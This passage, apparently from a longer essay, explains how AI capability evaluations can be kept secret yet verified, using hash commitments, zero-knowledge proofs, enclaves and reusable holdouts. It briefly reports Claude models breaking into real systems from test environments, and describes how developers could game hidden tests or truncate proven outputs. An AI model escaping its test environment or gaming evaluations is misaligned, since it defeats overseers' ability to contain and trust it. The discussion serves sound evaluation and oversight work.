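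Attackers still learned something, because the companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and did not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Those details narrow the search to older methods and suggest that looking for programming errors would waste time. Two laboratories had also succeeded separately, which suggests that a third could too.

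Defenders still learned that they should move to the post-quantum standards, which they could do without knowing how the attack worked. Both companies said they would move their own systems in the first half of 2027. The advice is less helpful to a bank with thousands of systems, because it is harder to decide which ones to replace first without the names of the weak algorithms.

Poor timing made the announcement more confusing. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) traces the events of that week. On Monday Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards themselves, which independent cryptographers considered impractical. On Wednesday the NSA urged a faster move to the same standards, citing private disclosures from AI companies, while a separate government statement denied that there was an "immediate and widespread threat". The companies explained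 on Saturday that the two discoveries were unrelated. By then Bitcoin had plunged, and a US official felt the need to say that "bank accounts are not being drained".

*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the lack of details allowed increasingly dire speculation, including claims that attackers had completely broken common forms of encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI could have prevented some of this speculation without naming the algorithms by explaining on Monday or Wednesday that there were two findings and that only one affected systems in use. Outsiders still have to take the finding itself on trust. Cryptographers know ways to prove that they have a secret without revealing it, but the joint statement offered no such proof.

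### Which lessons travel safely

Process failures are the safest lessons to share once someone has fixed them. They concern how an organisation works, such as a flag that switched off logging or a batch of transcripts that nobody scanned, and other organisations can look for the same fault without learning how to do anything dangerous. After Claude models broke into real systems from test environments run by outside partners, Anthropic, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices. Organisations can adopt those practices even if the details of the break-ins stay secret.

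Most flaws in tests are also safe to share. Evaluators can warn one another about a wrong answer key, an answer file left in the test environment or a format that is too easy. In the coffee test, the company could report that three machines were broken without naming any that the model had beaten. Embarrassment is the main obstacle to sharing such faults, and protections like those for pilots would address it better than stricter classification rules would.

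Weak elicitation is a flaw in a test too, but publishing the correction may help people misuse the model. Publishing successful transcripts, or weaknesses that nobody can yet fix, carries the same risk. For these, even the news that a method exists should first go to the people who can act on it.

Others may still benefit from a method they cannot see. The coffee company could run its method on a rival's model and report only the score. The rival would learn that its model could beat 22 machines instead of 4, and could add safeguards before release. The rival would still depend on the coffee company to test its next model.

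## Can a secret test be checked without being revealed?

When a company runs its secret test on a rival's model, either the rival has to risk handing over its model or the company has to risk handing over its method. If they publish only the score, everyone else has to take it on trust. Arms inspectors face a similar problem with nuclear warheads, and researchers have found a way for them to check a warhead without learning how it works. Similar tools for AI can show that an evaluator fixed a secret test in advance and ran it on a particular model, and that the score is correct, but they can't show that the test was a good one.

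### Checking a warhead without seeing inside

A future treaty might require countries to dismantle stored warheads. An inspector would want to know that each item is a real warhead. An image of the inside would prove this but also reveal the design. One older answer is an information barrier, a sealed instrument that takes the image and shows only a green or red light. The host has to trust that the instrument doesn't leak the image, and the inspector has to trust that the host hasn't rigged the light.

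In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) proposed a system that never records the secret image. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a procedure that convinces someone that a statement is true without teaching them anything else. The host fires neutrons through the warhead at a set of detectors. Before the inspection, the host secretly preloads each detector with an agreed total, say 1,000, minus the count it expects that detector to add. A genuine warhead therefore brings every detector to 1,000.

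| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret preload | 700 | 450 | 580 |
| Neutrons counted through a genuine warhead | 300 | 550 | 420 |
| Total for the genuine warhead | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Neutrons counted through a fake | 300 | 700 | 420 |
| Total for the fake | 1,000 | 1,150 | 1,000 |

The inspector sees only the totals. Three readings of 1,000 reveal nothing about the design, because the inspector could have predicted them before the warhead arrived. Real counts vary by chance, typically by about 32 either way for a total of 1,000, so the fake's reading of 1,150 is too high to be chance. The size of this variation depends only on the total, so it doesn't reveal the preload either.

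A dishonest host could preload the detectors with 700, 300 and 580 to suit the fake, which would then pass. To prevent this, the inspector also tests a reference warhead and chooses at random which set of detectors goes with which item. If the host has prepared one set for the real warhead and one for the fake, the inspector has a 50% chance of swapping them. If they are swapped, detector 2 shows 850 for the real warhead and 1,150 for the fake. After five rounds, the host's chance of escaping detection falls to about 3%. A host who cheats also risks revealing a secret, because the wrong totals give away something about the objects.

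An earlier paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, explains a related version with marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and pours that many marbles into both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles. If the buckets match within each pair, he can be fairly confident that the tenth pair matches too. Alice then empties one bag into each of the last two buckets, and Bob checks that the totals are equal.

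The 2014 method shows that other items match a reference warhead, so it needs at least one reference that the inspector already trusts, perhaps one the inspector picked from a missile on active duty. If the reference were a fake, identical fakes would pass.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tried the method at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory and reported the results in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). They used a pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under a hood in place of a warhead. Their seven detectors were glass tubes of gel containing tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons pass through. The tubes have no electronics that the host could tamper with or the inspector could use to spy. Ten exposures gave a target of 1,191 bubbles per tube.

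When the object matched the reference, the counts varied around the target about as much as expected by chance. Three of the four fakes gave counts that were clearly off target. In those three, the researchers had reversed the pattern, added a steel cube or removed one. In the fourth, they had replaced a steel cube with an aluminium one, and the difference was smaller. A genuine object would show a difference that large about 1.3% of the time, so an inspector would want to repeat the test. The experiment used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. It showed that the principle works, but not that an inspector could catch a skilful fake of a real warhead.

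### Fixing the test in advance

The warhead method works because the host has to fix the preloads before the inspector chooses. An AI evaluator can fix a test in advance with a hash commitment. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called its fingerprint here. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and with a sound hash function nobody has a practical way to make a second file that matches. The evaluator puts the tasks, scoring rules and pass mark into a file, publishes the fingerprint and keeps the file secret. After the test, an auditor reads the file, calculates its fingerprint and compares it with the published one.

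Suppose a company commits to 100 tasks and a danger threshold of 20% by sharing the fingerprint of the file that contains them. Its model then scores 40%. The company cannot convince the auditor that the threshold was always 50%, because a file with that number would have a different fingerprint.

If the company hashed only the threshold, anyone could find it by hashing every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and seeing which one matched. Adding a long random number to the file before hashing it prevents this. The company could also commit to several thresholds and later reveal only the convenient one, so the auditor needs to see every commitment the company made for that test.

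A timestamped commitment to a pass mark doesn't prove that the test came later. The software tool Falsify records such commitments, and its page gives an example from October 2026 in which evaluators hashed and timestamped six pass marks before testing a watermark for AI-generated text. The results met the marks in 8 of 12 outcomes. But according to the page, a timestamp shows only that the file existed by then. An evaluator could run the test privately, choose a pass mark to suit the result and then commit to it. An auditor can rule this out if the evaluator made the commitment before it had access to the model.

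The NSA could commit in this way to its secret threshold for a "covered frontier model". An attacker would learn nothing from the fingerprint, and a judge or a reviewer with a clearance could later confirm that the agency had not changed the threshold for one company.

### Proving the score

A company could commit to a fair test and then invent the score, or give the test to a weaker model. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how to rule out both. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. The developer then runs the test and, for each answer, produces a short proof, called a zkSNARK, that a model with those weights gave that answer. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. A further proof can combine the answers so that outsiders learn only the total score,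 such as 12 out of 100. A user who later receives a suspicious answer can ask the developer to prove that the same model produced it.

South and colleagues' system could handle only tiny models. It needed 46 minutes to prove one step (typically one token) of a toy language model, although anyone could check the proof in under three seconds. Another system from 2024, zkLLM, could handle much larger models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed it at 388 seconds for one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. Two faster systems followed in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, and Solberg's *Sable* (2026) described the other. The table's figures for FlashProve also come from Solberg.

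| System | Parameters in the model | Proving speed | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 | 46 minutes for one step | Yes |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |

Proofs still cost far more than running the model. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and Solberg prices a proof for 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents. AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens on a hacking task. If an evaluator could split one such attempt into pieces of 4,096 tokens, the proofs would cost about $780 and occupy one GPU for 13 days. The real cost would be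 higher, because frontier models are larger and proofs take disproportionately longer when the context is long.

These proofs also don't cover the original model. Ordinary AI calculations can round numbers differently from one run to the next, so both new systems prove scores for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. In Solberg's test, that version's preferred next token differed from the original's at about 14% of positions, so the original might score differently. Sable also leaks a little information about the weights with each proof, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely. It therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

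By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token of a reply. An optional setting checks every token, but by a looser standard. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, also points out that FlashProve accepts a reply even if someone has cut it short. In a test for dangerous abilities, a company could stop the model just before the dangerous step and still present a valid proof.

Some answers are also hard to grade inside a proof. Multiple-choice answers are easy, but if the model writes a program, the proof has to show that the program ran correctly. South and colleagues describe this as much harder to do while keeping the program private. In a hacking test, the proof would have to cover the simulated network as well.

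*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a check that needs less computation. The developer commits to a record of the whole calculation, which takes about 6 milliseconds, and then reveals only the part along one path through the network. The checker sees only a sample of the calculation, and the developer still has to reveal the weights on that path.

### Running a private test on a private model

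Secure hardware usually takes much less computation than a cryptographic proof, but it requires more trust. An enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory is encrypted by the chip, so even the machine's owner cannot read it. The chip also signs an attestation, a statement that identifies the software running inside. The coffee company and its rival could both check the attestation, send in the encrypted method and model, and receive only the score.

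*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which the auditor uploads the test and the developer uploads the model after the enclave has attested to its software. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, with hashes of the test and the model. Users can later check that the model answering them has the same hash as the one tested.

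The prototype's enclave had no GPU, so Schnabl and colleagues used a small, compressed Llama model. It produced fewer than 2 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. Each 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches its run on ordinary processors without an enclave. The compressed model also scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one. Schnabl and colleagues expected an enclave with a GPU to reduce the extra cost to perhaps five times.

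In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) used such an enclave to test Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The private prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The independent institute AVERI kept the prompts and answers encrypted, and its staff graded the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own private prompts. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, report a computing overhead of less than 5%, but they took this figure from a 2023 Nvidia article rather than measuring it. They found that legal agreements and reviewing each other's code had become a bigger obstacle than computing overhead.

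An enclave keeps data secret only if the chip maker and the cloud provider don't conspire against the user. In this test, Google owned the model, supplied the cloud computer, and signed and verified the attestation. AVERI also couldn't inspect some of Google's code, so it could not fully confirm that the software kept AVERI's prompts inside the enclave. AVERI knowingly accepted these limits. An evaluator that distrusted Google would want a different company to run the cloud and check the attestation.

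Researchers have also found ways to attack enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues cite several, the latest from 2025. They suggest running the same audit on chips from different makers, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. This makes a false score harder to pass off but a leak more likely, because an attacker can steal the test by breaking any one of the chips.

### What zero out of 100 means

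Even a score that everyone accepts as correct can be misleading. Suppose a model fails all 100 independent attempts at a dangerous task. A model that succeeds 3% of the time would fail all 100 attempts in about 5% of such tests, since 0.97^100 is about 0.05. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 3%, not zero.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
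| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 37% chance of failing all 100 attempts in a test. If users then make 10,000 attempts, about 100 will succeed. A report that a model "never succeeded" on a secret test is nearly meaningless without the number of attempts, which evaluators could usually publish without helping an attacker.

The bound also assumes that the attempts are independent. Ten attempts at each of ten tasks give less evidence about the danger than one attempt at each of 100 tasks, because a model that lacks one piece of knowledge may fail the same task every time.

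### How scores give away a hidden test

Each time an evaluator reports a score, it reveals a little about the hidden test. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions and a developer can submit answers as often as it likes. The developer changes one answer at a time and checks whether the score rises or falls. After 101 submissions, it knows the whole answer key. Running the test in an enclave doesn't prevent this, because the enclave still has to release the score.

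A score can also be misleading when nobody is trying to cheat. Suppose a developer has 27 versions of a model, each of which would average 50% over many tests. On a test of 100 questions, luck typically moves a score by about 5 points, so the best of the 27 will probably get about 60%. Trask and colleagues cite a study in which a frontier developer had tested 27 private versions on a public leaderboard and published the top scorer. If a developer instead picks the version with the lowest score on a hidden test of dangerous abilities, the model looks safer than it is.

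*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposed the reusable holdout, in which developers get an open practice set and can query the hidden questions only through a program. In one version, the program compares the model's scores on the two sets. If the scores are close, it reports the practice score, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden questions. Otherwise, it reports the hidden score with a small random error added.

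For example, if a model scores 31% on the practice set and 30% on the hidden set, the program reports 31%. The developer then trains the model on the practice questions, and the scores rise to 60% and 33%. The program reports a figure near 33%, so the developer learns that most of the improvement did not carry over to the hidden set, but cannot work out individual answers from small changes in the score.

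This protection eventually runs out. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of false leads that the method can handle grows with the square of the size of the hidden set, so ten times as many questions can handle about a hundred times as many false leads. The paper's own method gives only yes-or-no answers. Random error is also a problem near a danger threshold. If the threshold is 20%, for example, a true score of 19% might come out as 21%. For a decision about release, saving some questions for one final test is simpler. AILuminate keeps a reserve of prompts that no model has processed, and Trask and colleagues used it for their test.

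### A perfect proof of a bad test

In the invented case, the four evaluators who got 12% could have committed to the tasks and the 20% threshold, run the test in an enclave and proved the score. All the proofs would have been valid, but the model could still have scored 40% with better elicitation. South and colleagues acknowledge that such an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

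A proof also cannot show that the 100 tasks represent a real danger. Warhead inspectors avoid this problem by starting with a real warhead and checking whether other items match it. AI evaluators have no such reference, so someone who knows the subject has to read the tasks and judge whether they resemble what an attacker would need to do. A hash commitment lets that person confirm that they are reading the test the evaluator committed to, but it does not help them judge the tasks.

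Enclaves could help with elicitation by letting evaluators use a secret method without seeing it. Evaluator A could put its method into an enclave, and the other four could bring in the next model, which scored 15% with their usual prompts. They would get a score of 35% and learn that their own figure was far too low. But this works only for methods that somebody has already found.
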